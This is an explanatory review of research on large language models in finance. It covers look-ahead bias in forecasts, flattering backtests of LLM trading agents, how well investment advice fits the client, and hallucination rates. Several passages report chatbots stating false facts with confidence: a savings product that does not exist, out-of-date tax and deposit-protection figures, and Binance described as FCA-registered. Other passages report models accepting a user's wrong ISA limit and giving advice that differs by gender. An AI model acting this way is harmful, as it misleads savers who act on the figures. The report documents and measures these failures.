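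Recall was best for famous companies and recent years. Over the whole period, GPT-4o's average error on month-end share prices was 11% for the largest companies and 25% for the smallest. Tests that use a handful of well-known shares are therefore the most likely to be distorted by recall.

Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date may not stop it from using later information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter was above 2.5%. When the instruction was only in the system message (a developer's standing instructions to the model), GPT-4o got 97.6% right for the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for the later ones. When the user's request repeated the instruction, it declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69% of the rest right.

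That drop does not show that the instruction worked. The model may have been unable to use what it had learned, or it may have produced the kind of answer a forecaster in 2010 would have given. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can tell these apart from the answers alone. A correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one from a lack of skill or imitation, so scores for periods inside the training data do not measure forecasting ability.

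Forecasts made in real time avoid the ambiguity. In *ChatMacro*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation before the figures came out. Most of these forecasts were inaccurate and out of date, but ChatGPT's simulated forecasts for past periods were about as good as those of standard methods.

### What removing names and dates fixes

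Researchers often try to prevent recall by masking, or deleting names, dates and other identifying details, but a model can sometimes identify the company from the text that remains. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took chief executives' opening remarks from earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts, and replaced names, places, dates and figures with placeholders. GPT-4o still named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Its success rate was 66% for a wider group of large companies and 31% for small ones. It correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a masked passage that mentioned only production bottlenecks, shipping delays, a large order and a retail network.

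A masked company is harder to identify from a short text. Given a single masked headline, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time for the largest companies and 0.6% for the smallest. Both rates are above chance but far too low to explain strong forecasts across all companies.

Companies and years seem even harder to identify from accounts without any text. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the company behind 10,000 of their anonymised statements, and it was right 0.07% of the time. It got the year right in 3% of cases, and nearly always guessed 2019, 2020 or 2021. Its earnings predictions were also unusually poor for 2008, 2009 and 2020. If it had recognised those years, it would have predicted more falls in earnings because of the crises.

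Lopez-Lira and colleagues would call this evidence incomplete, because a model that can't name a company may still use what it has learned about companies of that type in that period. They also cite work in which altering the figures in financial statements reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o's predictions to chance. *Caution Ahead*, a paper from the University of Chicago's business school, attributes much of AI models' apparent superiority in accounting and finance to artefacts of the models.

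The neural network is the best reason to think that Kim and colleagues' 60% is mostly genuine prediction. It reached the same accuracy after learning only from earlier years' accounts, so it could not have known the results in advance. On 2023 earnings, most of which companies reported after GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended, the network got 59.1% right and GPT-4 Turbo 59.0%. That is only one year, but a model can evidently score about 60% without recalling any results.

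The evidence for their trading results is weaker. Each June, Kim and colleagues bought shares in the companies for which GPT-4 Turbo most confidently predicted higher earnings, and bet against those for which it most confidently predicted lower ones. This earned more than 12% a year beyond what the portfolio's exposure to well-known market patterns would explain. However, GPT-4 Turbo's training data covers nearly all of the test period. The strategy also did especially well with small companies, whose shares are often expensive to trade, and it would be easy to copy. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same accounts, made the opposite prediction to GPT-4 Turbo for only 6% of them, so investors using different chatbots could buy the same shares and push up the price.

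When Wang and colleagues removed names, dates and years from the texts, Qwen3-32B's correlation fell slightly on the filing day, from 0.076 to 0.072, and more on the next day, from 0.039 to 0.028. They conclude that the signal does not depend on recalling outcomes from explicit identifiers, and the filing-day result supports that. But the masked texts kept all the other words and figures, so the model had more clues than GPT-4o had in the masked earnings calls.

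Masking company names can also improve a forecast. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), GPT-3.5 classified news headlines as good or bad for a company, and a simulated strategy traded on its answers. The strategy earned more when the names were removed from the headlines, even though the test period fell within the period covered by the training data. Information about the companies from the training data seems to have interfered with the model's reading of the news, especially for large companies.

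Some uses of a model on old documents avoid this problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. That knowledge would not change an inventory value copied from a 2007 filing, but it would change a list of the filing's most important risks, because a model that has read about the 2008 crisis will probably notice the mortgage risks first.

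Researchers disagree about how to handle tasks affected by leaks. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework, argues that economists can manage these leaks through model choice and study design. Some groups, for example, train models only on text from before a given date. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a way to detect the bias rather than remove it.

### Six months and five stocks

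Trading tests can flatter a strategy in ways other than look-ahead bias. The usual method is a backtest, which simulates the strategy's trades on past prices. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, reviewed how earlier studies had tested LLM trading systems. FinMem was tested on five shares over six months, FinAgent on six shares over six months, and TradingAgents on three shares over three months. The longest test the paper lists lasted two years.

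Many of these studies chose shares such as Tesla and Amazon, which became famous partly because their prices had already risen so much. A test that leaves out companies that shrank or went bankrupt suffers from survivorship bias. A short test also makes it easier to try many versions of a strategy and publish one that happened to work, a practice called data snooping.

Li and colleagues first repeated a published test covering October 2022 to April 2023. The table compares the gains FinMem's developers reported, the gains Li and colleagues got when they ran the same system with GPT-4o, and the gains from buying and holding the share.

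| Share | Buy and hold | FinMem, as published | FinMem, repeated with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 5.3% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 16.2% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | −20.1% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | 12.8% |

An investor who split her money equally among the four shares and held them would have gained 7.6%. The published results imply a gain of 31.6%, and the repeat implies 3.6%. Tesla accounts for about half of the published gain and for the repeat's largest shortfall.

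Li and colleagues then extended the test to the years 2004 to 2024. FinMem and FinAgent still beat buy-and-hold on Tesla, but on Netflix they earned 12.6% and 16.8% a year, while buy-and-hold earned 23.9%. Finally, they replaced the well-known companies with shares picked by a rule, including companies that later disappeared from the market. With randomly chosen shares, 91 in all, buy-and-hold earned 6.7% a year, FinAgent earned 4.5% and FinMem lost slightly. The LLM strategies had smaller worst falls, of 28% and 24%, compared with 35% for buy-and-hold.

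The result was less clear for shares that had recently risen. FinAgent earned 14.0% a year on them, compared with 9.9% for buy-and-hold. But its Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary) was only 0.10, compared with 0.38 for buy-and-hold. These figures are averages over many shares and periods, so a few very large gains probably raised FinAgent's average return without making it dependable. Overall, the LLM strategies were too cautious when markets rose and took too much risk when they fell.

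These results are worse than they look, because look-ahead bias should have helped the models. Li and colleagues gave the strategies only documents from before each test period, but the language models' training data already covered most of those twenty years. The strategies still mostly did worse than buying and holding.

Frequent trading also costs money. Li and colleagues assumed a broker's fee of at least $0.99 per order. An investor who places one order every trading day would pay about $250 a year, or 2.5% of a $10,000 account, while one who buys once and holds would pay the fee only once.

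### Live tests

In a live test, the model cannot have seen the outcome because it has not happened when the model decides. Lopez-Lira and Tang also worked with Peng and colleagues on the Herculean benchmark, which includes live trading from August 3 to September 30, 2026. Each of the 30 model-framework pairs traded Microsoft, Tesla, Apple and Nvidia for 42 trading days. Before the market opened each day, the agent chose to buy, sell or hold each stock, using only information public by the previous day's close.

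"Buy" meant owning the share that day, "sell" meant betting against it and "hold" meant having no position. An agent that answered "hold" every day would therefore earn nothing, even if the share rose. The benchmark compares the agents with an investor who bought the shares at the start and kept them. For a saver, a fund that tracks the whole market would be a better comparison, because these four shares are famous past winners.

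Peng and colleagues tested the same 30 pairs on hedging, weekly research reports and auditing, and a different pair came first in each of the four tasks. The rankings had little in common across tasks, so an agent's skill at auditing does little to predict how well it will trade.

Two months is far too short to show that an agent can beat the market. Suppose an agent is skilled enough to beat an index by 5 percentage points a year on average, which would be an exceptional record for a professional. If it holds only a few shares, its return might easily differ from the index's by 20 points in a typical year through luck alone. Over two months, the expected gain from skill is 0.8 points, while the typical effect of luck is about 8 points. The skilled agent would trail the index 46% of the time. It would need about 64 years of results before its average lead was twice as large as the uncertainty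 from luck.

Contests with many entrants can also make an unskilled agent look skilled. If 30 agents with no skill traded independently for two months, the best of them would finish about 17 points ahead of the index on average. Agents that trade the same four shares are not independent, so the winner's lead would probably be smaller, but it would still be mostly luck. Real-money contests such as Nof1's Alpha Arena add actual prices and costs, but a few weeks of real trading are as noisy as the same period of simulated trading.

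Adding decisions would improve a live test more than adding weeks. Each agent could rank several hundred companies every week, for example, instead of trading four. Wang and colleagues could detect a very weak signal because they had tens of thousands of filings, enough for lucky and unlucky calls to largely cancel out.

Earnings and economic statistics are even better suited to live testing, because thousands of new figures come out every quarter and forecasts of them can be checked within weeks. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) asks models to estimate economic indicators before the official release. Researchers could do the same for company earnings by recording a model's forecast and the analysts' average on the day before each announcement. After a single reporting season, they would have thousands of comparisons, all based on results the model could not have seen in training.

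## Fitting advice to the client

Unlike a share forecast, investment advice has to fit the person who receives it. Researchers test whether a model can do this by describing a client, asking for a portfolio and checking whether the portfolio changes when the client's details change.

### Two clients with the same answer

To make a suitable recommendation, an adviser needs to know the client's goals and time horizon, which determine how much money they need and when. Income, dependants and liquid savings (money the client can spend at short notice) determine whether a falling market would force them to sell. Most of these facts bear on risk capacity. The adviser can judge risk tolerance from what the client says about losses and, more reliably, from what they did in the last crash.

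Advisers usually work out the largest loss the client could afford and the largest the client could tolerate, then use the smaller one as the limit rather than averaging them. They then check whether the resulting portfolio can plausibly meet the client's goal, and if it can't, the goal has to change.

Two clients may both call themselves "moderately aggressive". One is 35, with a steady salary, a cash reserve and about 30 years until retirement. The other is 62, will retire in two years, and will then need 30,000 a year from his savings of 300,000. An adviser who turns "moderately aggressive" into 80% in shares gives both the same portfolio. If shares then fall by 40%, the older client loses 96,000 of his 240,000 in shares, more than three years of withdrawals. Once he retires, he has to sell some of what is left every year, whatever the price. The younger client loses the same proportion,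 but her reserve covers emergencies, and she can buy shares at the lower price with what she saves from her salary.

With 40% in shares, the same fall would cost the older client 48,000, or about a year and a half of spending. If that is the most he could absorb, his capacity sets the limit at about 40%, however calm he feels about losses.

His bigger problem is that drawing 30,000 a year from 300,000 uses up the money in about eleven years, even if it earns 2% a year above inflation. Unless another pension starts by his mid-seventies, a good adviser would discuss retiring later or spending less before discussing shares. Most of the tests below score only the portfolio, so a model would get no credit for pointing this out.

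### Early tests

In *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) described four American investors to GPT-4 and compared the portfolios it suggested with those of a robo-adviser, an automated service that builds a portfolio from a client's answers to a questionnaire. They phrased the request as a hypothetical because GPT-4 would not otherwise suggest specific products.

For a 30-year-old with a 40-year horizon and a high risk tolerance, GPT-4 and the robo-adviser both recommended 90% in shares. For the same investor with a low risk tolerance, GPT-4 recommended 40% and the robo-adviser 55%. For a 60-year-old with a five-year horizon and a high risk tolerance, GPT-4 recommended 63% and the robo-adviser 39%. If share prices fell 40%, the older client would lose 75,600 with GPT-4's portfolio and 46,800 with the robo-adviser's.

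Fieberg and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could give suitable advice but was rather insensitive to the investment horizon. They also found that its portfolios did as well as the robo-adviser's after adjusting for risk. That comparison covers December 2016 to May 2023, and GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021, so look-ahead bias may have improved its results.

Other early results were similar. Hens and Nordlie (2024) had ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard judge investors' risk profiles from a set of client cases. In half of the cases, the models' scores did not differ significantly from those of bank experts, and the differences were economically small. In a later version, Hens and Nordlie added that the models were not good at explaining their scores. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, extended the 2023 test to 32 models and 64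 investor profiles. They found the advice generally suitable, and larger models responded more to the client's characteristics than smaller ones did.

### Heuristic collapse

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked which facts about a client actually move the portfolio. They generated 1,000 synthetic clients, varying ten characteristics:

| Characteristic | Range |
|---|---|
| Age | 25 to 75 |
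| Annual income | $15,000 to $920,000 |
| Savings | $0 to about $8.2 million |
| Debt | $0 to about $2 million |
| Dependants | 0 to 5 |
| Risk tolerance | Conservative, moderate, moderately aggressive, aggressive |
| Investment timeline | 1–5, 5–15, 15–30 or more than 30 years |
| Investment experience, education, marital status | 4 or 5 levels each |

The sampling method spreads each characteristic over its whole range and keeps the characteristics almost uncorrelated. This makes it possible to tell whether an adviser is responding to age or to wealth, which is hard with real clients because older people tend to have more savings. However, the ranges also allow unlikely clients, such as a 75-year-old with a timeline of more than 30 years.

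Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and explained their choices. Ross and Lo then trained a simple statistical program to predict each model's allocations from the client's characteristics. Unlike the language models, the program can be inspected, so they could measure how much of its predictive power came from each characteristic. For GPT-4o's allocation to shares, the program explained 88% of the variation between clients, and risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the program's predictive power. Very roughly, then, clients' own descriptions of their risk tolerance accounted for three-quarters of the variation in how much GPT-4o put in shares.

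The table shows the weight of risk tolerance for each model, first without web search and then with it.

| Model | Shares | Bonds | Cash and savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% → 80.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 82.4% → 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% → 61.8% | 57.6% → 54.4% | 36.5% → 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% → 62.5% | 38.9% → 45.5% | 22.9% → 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% → 51.1% | 51.9% → 43.1% | Liquid assets weigh more |

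The paper's main text gives the overall range as 57 to 88%, slightly narrower than the detailed results for shares. Age and timeline mattered less than risk tolerance, and income hardly mattered at all. The exception was tax-advantaged accounts, where whether the client was saving for education had the most influence, which makes sense because the menu included a college savings plan.

Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse: a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two prominent ones. To measure it, they square each characteristic's share of the weight and add up the squares. The result would be 1 if one characteristic carried all the weight and 0.1 if ten carried equal weight. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares. Reading a few recommendations would not reveal the problem, because each explanation can mention the client's age and debts even if neither changed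 the portfolio.

### Should one answer dominate?

The favourable studies and Ross and Lo's both find that models follow stated risk tolerance closely, but they disagree about whether that is good. In basic portfolio theory, every investor should hold the same diversified mix of risky assets plus some safe ones, and only the investor's risk preference decides the split. By that standard, a model that follows risk tolerance advises well. Ross and Lo instead judge the models by suitability rules, which also require advice to fit the client's capacity to take risk. They add that people overstate their risk tolerance when markets rise and understate it after losses, so even a portfolio that matches the stated preference may be wrong.

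The regulatory standard matters more for someone like the older client, who will soon live on his portfolio. But Ross and Lo don't say how much weight a good adviser would give to risk tolerance, and it would not be small. If clients combine tolerance and capacity at random, and each is the lower one half of the time, an adviser who always goes by the lower of the two would give tolerance about half of the weight. The other half would be spread over age, timeline, savings and other facts about the client. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini are close to that, at 54 to 55% for shares, while GPT-4o is far from it. The newer models could still put the remaining weight on the wrong facts, but "collapse" describes GPT-4o much better than GPT-5.4.

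### A model's own risk profile

When a user says little about themselves, a model may assume a default type of investor. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, looked for these defaults in three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. They told each model to suppose it was an individual investor and gave it the broker Charles Schwab's risk questionnaire 100 times. The questionnaire has two questions about time horizon and five about risk tolerance. They then repeated the test with personas, such as a risk-averse individual or an investor in their fifties.

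| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Professional experience | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.1 |

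The figures are average risk tolerance scores, with higher scores meaning more tolerance for risk. With no persona, GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive and varied the most between runs. Gemini scored as moderate and gave almost the same answers every time. Llama was the most cautious but still scored as moderate. All three answered as long-term investors, which is a poor assumption for a client two years from retirement.

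Every persona moved the risk scores in a sensible direction, but the answers about investment horizon were odder. Gemini gave a much shorter horizon as a risk-seeking investor than as a risk-averse one, while GPT-4o did the opposite. Wealth moved the risk scores by 16 to 24 points, which seems to conflict with Ross and Lo's finding that income barely counted. The results probably differ because Cho and colleagues gave the models one trait at a time. A model told only that someone is poor has to use that fact, but it may stop using it once the profile also includes an explicit statement about risk. Answering a questionnaire in character is also a different task from advising someone, so these scores don't show what portfolio a client would get.

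### The same person on another day

If a model relies heavily on one answer, that answer needs to be reliable. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers. In 41% of 3,712 households, the same person chose a different answer the second time. Some had probably changed their minds because of the financial crisis between the interviews, but the average answer barely moved. In a separate study with no crisis in between, about a third of people changed their rating by at least two points on a 0–10 scale within six months. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* examines how the order of the options in robo-advisers' questionnaires can also shift the answers.

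Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used these repeated answers to test seven models in October 2026. They described 800 of the households to every model twice, with the same age, education, income, net worth and financial assets. The two descriptions differed only in the person's risk answer, which came from 2007 in one and 2009 in the other.

| Model | Average change in share allocation | Change if the answer differed | Change when repeating the same prompt |
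|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 points | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The study's sample prompt describes a 46-year-old with $37,000 in financial assets. For that client, a 30-percentage-point change moves about $11,000 into or out of shares because of a single answer. The models' advice changed little when the same prompt was repeated or reworded, for instance to say that the adviser must act in the client's best interest.

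The advice should move somewhat with the client's answer, because the answer contains information. Bakshi and colleagues use a standard formula from test reliability theory to estimate how much. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, and the household's other facts predicted 21% of the variation in the answer. The part of the answer that those facts don't predict therefore has a reliability of (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. If a client's answer rises by one level, the best estimate of their real attitude rises by only about a third of a level. By this measure, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have.

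That multiple depends on assumptions. One is that the differences between the 2007 and 2009 answers were all noise, though some surely reflected real changes. If the true reliability were 0.8, higher than that of any single question the researchers know of, six models would still overreact by 30 to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right. The swings themselves don't depend on such assumptions.

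The advice was least stable for young clients, changing by 20 points on average for people under 40 and 10 points for people of 60 and over. This is partly because the models limit how much older clients hold in shares. In a separate test, clients who gave the boldest possible answer got about 85% in shares if they were under 40 and 55% if they were 60 or over. So the newest models do use age, more than GPT-4 used the investment horizon in 2023. With 55% in shares, the older client would still lose 66,000 if shares fell 40%. But these prompts mentioned neither a retirement date nor spending needs, so the models could not have allowed for them.

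### Advice in the client's own words

Real users don't write tidy profiles of their finances. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 American adults describe their finances and ask an LLM about spending and investing. They simulated lifetimes in which people followed GPT-5.2's advice every year, with realistic pay, job losses and market returns. In each simulated year, the program picked a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, replaced its financial details with the simulated person's, and sent the prompt to the model.

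The results were better than Ross and Lo's might suggest. Under the model's advice, nearly everyone would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and the proportion in shares would fall with age after 45. Almost all the simulated savers had more than $10,000 saved by the age of 30, while many of the real respondents did not have that much at any age. The model handled adjustments less well. It recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It favoured round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules, and it let portfolios drift with the market. For instance, if the older client starts with half of his 300,000 in shares and they rise by 50%, his portfolio is 60% in shares, and he is more exposed to a crash just as he stops work.

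The advice also depended on who wrote the prompt. Following the advice given to men led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than following the advice given to women. Advice given to people with high financial literacy had a similar advantage over advice given to those with low literacy. To separate the effect of wording from that of gender, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that did not mention gender. About two-thirds of the gender gap in diversified share funds came from what men and women wrote, and one-third came from the label. Labels for race made no difference.

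This conflicts with the 2025 study by Fieberg and colleagues, which found no gender discrimination in 32 models. The two teams used different models and prompts. The 2025 profiles stated the investor's risk preference, which may have left little for gender to influence. When people write their own prompts and leave out their risk preference, a model has more room to guess it from a stereotype. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

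### Human advisers standardise too

Human advisers can also tailor advice poorly. Foerster and colleagues (2017), cited by Bakshi and colleagues, found that they often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professionals and ordinary people to recommend portfolios for invented investors. Both groups responded to the investor's characteristics roughly in line with theory, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their recommendations. In a 2026 follow-up, according to Bakshi and colleagues, the same team found that an LLM responded about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance as human advisers did.

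In the most direct comparison, researchers at King's Business School in London gave 190 private bankers and several LLMs the same ten fictional clients and asked them to choose one of seven portfolios for each, numbered from the safest to the riskiest. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported an average choice of 3.68 for the bankers. When the prompt contained nothing about the adviser, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower. The bankers tended to project their own preferences onto clients. Those who held more shares also reported more shares in their real clients' portfolios, although this link was weaker among older and more experienced advisers.

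The published study covers nine LLMs. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of them chose safer portfolios than the bankers and responded less to differences between clients. Some newer models chose riskier ones, and one GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched the bankers' overall pattern. The researchers estimate that £100,000 would grow to about £230,700 over 20 years with the average human recommendation and £189,100 with the most cautious LLM. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would cut the human total to about £190,300, removing nearly all of the difference.

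The findings that LLMs respond less to clients and that they respond three times as strongly to risk tolerance can both be true. LLMs may react strongly to an explicit label but weakly to a description from which they have to infer one, and in the London study the adviser had to judge the client's attitude from a description of their wealth, income, experience and way of life. It also matters that the fictional clients were wealthy and that the bankers had answered in late 2019 and early 2020. Rich clients usually have a high capacity for loss, so caution limits their growth and protects them from little. The older client, with 300,000 to live on, is better off with an adviser that errs on the side of caution.

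### What makes the fit better

Asking the client about a changed answer helps most. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 200 households by showing the models a previous risk answer and a new one that differed by one level. When the models advised without asking about the change, the share allocation moved by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser asked, it moved by only 1.9 points if the client said they had picked the wrong statement, and by slightly more than 33.5 points if they said they had changed their mind. This is the best case, because the researchers supplied the question and scripted clear replies.

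Telling the model that risk answers are unreliable worked less well. It roughly halved the swing, but it also halved the response to a change the client had confirmed. It moved clients toward middle-of-the-road portfolios too, so people who said they would take no risk at all got 22% in shares instead of 4%.

Adding answers about three specific investments didn't help much either. Most models' advice became more cautious and varied less between clients, but it was no steadier relative to those differences. Asking several versions of the same risk question might work better. By a standard formula, averaging the answers to three equally good questions would raise the reliability from 0.47 to 0.73, though nobody has tried this with the models.

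A model also has to understand the client's replies. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), participants played investors with set preferences while a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, interviewed them. The model identified 70% of the preferences correctly, compared with 85% for a human expert. For two of the three investor types, it was about as good as the expert or slightly worse. For the third, a risk-taking investor looking for undervalued companies, it identified 53% correctly, close to chance. Some participants confused terms such as growth and value shares, and the model sometimes filled in preferences that the person had not expressed.

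The participants then discussed four companies with the model and ranked them. Without a client profile, the correlation between their ranking and an expert's was 0.11. It was 0.48 with a profile that had captured most of their preferences and −0.23 with a bad one, so participants did worse with a bad profile than with none. A larger model would probably interview people better, but misunderstanding a client would still make the advice worse.

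More detailed prompts bring smaller gains. In the lifetime simulations, Choukhmane and colleagues also tried a structured prompt that set out the person's finances, referred to life-cycle planning and asked the model to act in the user's interest. Spending became smoother and the model relied less on rules of thumb, but it still did not rebalance portfolios. Few savers would write such a prompt, but an app could write it from their account data.

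In Ross and Lo's test, web search spread the money over more products but made different clients' portfolios more alike for all three GPT-5.4 models. For the largest model, the average overlap between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Two LLM judges preferred the explanations this model wrote after searching, which cited current interest rates and engaged more with details such as the client's debts. A client who read only the explanation would have thought the advice had become more personal. The models hardly ever searched unless the prompt required it.

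This makes personalisation hard to score from single replies. *ShiJianBench (2026)*, a benchmark of long conversations with AI advisers, uses an LLM judge to give 0, 1 or 2 points for adapting to the client's risk profile, holdings, cash, goals and worries. That should catch generic advice, but an adviser can mention all of these and still recommend the same portfolio to everyone. Changing one fact about the client at a time and comparing the advice is a better check. The main audit by Bakshi and colleagues, including its robustness checks, took 47,264 requests and cost about $98, so a firm could easily afford to run the same test on its own returning clients.

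## False facts and slanted recommendations

Advice can reflect a client's age, savings and plans but quote an outdated tax rate, or be factually accurate but recommend putting most of the money into a few famous American companies. A saver can look up the tax rate, but checking facts would not reveal the lopsided portfolio because none of the statements are false.

### Why a model states a wrong figure

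An LLM learns by predicting how texts continue, which works better for some facts than for others. A model trained on thousands of worked examples of compound interest can do the sum with new figures. But it can't work out from patterns in its training data what one particular bank paid on a one-year savings account last March. If that rate appeared in the data once or not at all, the model has still learned what savings rates look like, so it can give a false figure, such as 4.35%, that looks as plausible as the true one.

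*Why language models hallucinate* proves that language models would make errors even if their training text contained none. To write only valid answers, a model must in effect be able to judge whether an answer is valid. Where it can't tell valid answers from invalid ones, it will write some invalid ones. The proof allows for a model that avoids errors by always replying "I don't know", but such a model would be useless.

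Developers could train models to admit ignorance more often, but most tests reward guessing. On a mock CFA exam, for example, a model can earn a mark by guessing but not by answering "I don't know". Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, argues that such scoring pushes developers to train models that attempt every question.

### What the hallucination rate counts

The firm's own test, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong guesses. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. They cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities, and models answer them without a search tool.

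This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 18 wrong, and answers the other 12 partially or not at all, its rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%, although only 18 of its 100 replies were false.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
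|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The GPT figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In late October, the firm reported the figures for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort. The other two are from the leaderboard in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

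The hallucination rate is easy to misread without the accuracy figure. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the leaderboard, with 79% of answers correct at maximum effort. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it got only about 12% wrong and left about 9% partial or unanswered. Yet that implies a hallucination rate of very roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it often declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

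These figures don't show how often a chatbot will misstate a pension rule, because the test questions are hard by design, most savers' questions are easier, and many chatbots can search the web. But the differences in how models respond when they don't know an answer probably do carry over. Two models that do equally well on a finance exam may differ greatly in this respect, and a saver who sees a single confident figure can't tell which kind of model produced it.

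### Tests on money questions

In September 2025 the UK consumer group Which? put 40 everyday questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts marked the 228 answers, and it published the results that November. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that one question, "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?", contained a deliberate mistake. The annual limit for an individual savings account (ISA), which shelters savings and investments from tax, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and explained how to invest £25,000, which could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the extra £5,000.

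This error differs from guessing a savings rate, because the limit had been £20,000 since 2017 and had almost certainly appeared many times in both models' training data. The models accepted the user's figure instead of checking it, and training a model to say "I don't know" would not fix that.

In 2026, Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 questions, all about personal finance. Average accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Experts graded the answers on a 20-point scale, so a score of 67% does not mean that a third of the answers were wrong. The tools did well on questions about how equity release works and how much the state pension is worth. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates.

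Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative. That is a fair criticism of the ranking, because Perplexity came first in the 2025 test and shared last place in this one, but it is a weaker defence of the individual errors. OpenAI said its own runs with search switched on gave different results. That is plausible, but it would mean the accuracy a saver gets depends on a setting they may not know about.

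Many of the errors involved facts that change with time or place. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. A higher-rate taxpayer who relied on the old 20% rate for shares would set aside £2,000 for a taxable gain of £10,000 but owe £2,400. ChatGPT sent someone looking for a lost pension to a service that had closed. On travel insurance, three tools gave information that was useless to a British customer, and ChatGPT cited American websites.

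Some errors do more harm than others. In Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, ChatGPT gave the UK deposit protection limit as £85,000, although it had risen to £120,000 in December 2025. A saver with £100,000 might open a second account unnecessarily. Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance* reports that Claude told a beginner that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was registered with the FCA, when the exchange had been ordered to stop regulated activities in the UK in 2021. The second error is more harmful because the beginner needed to know about that order.

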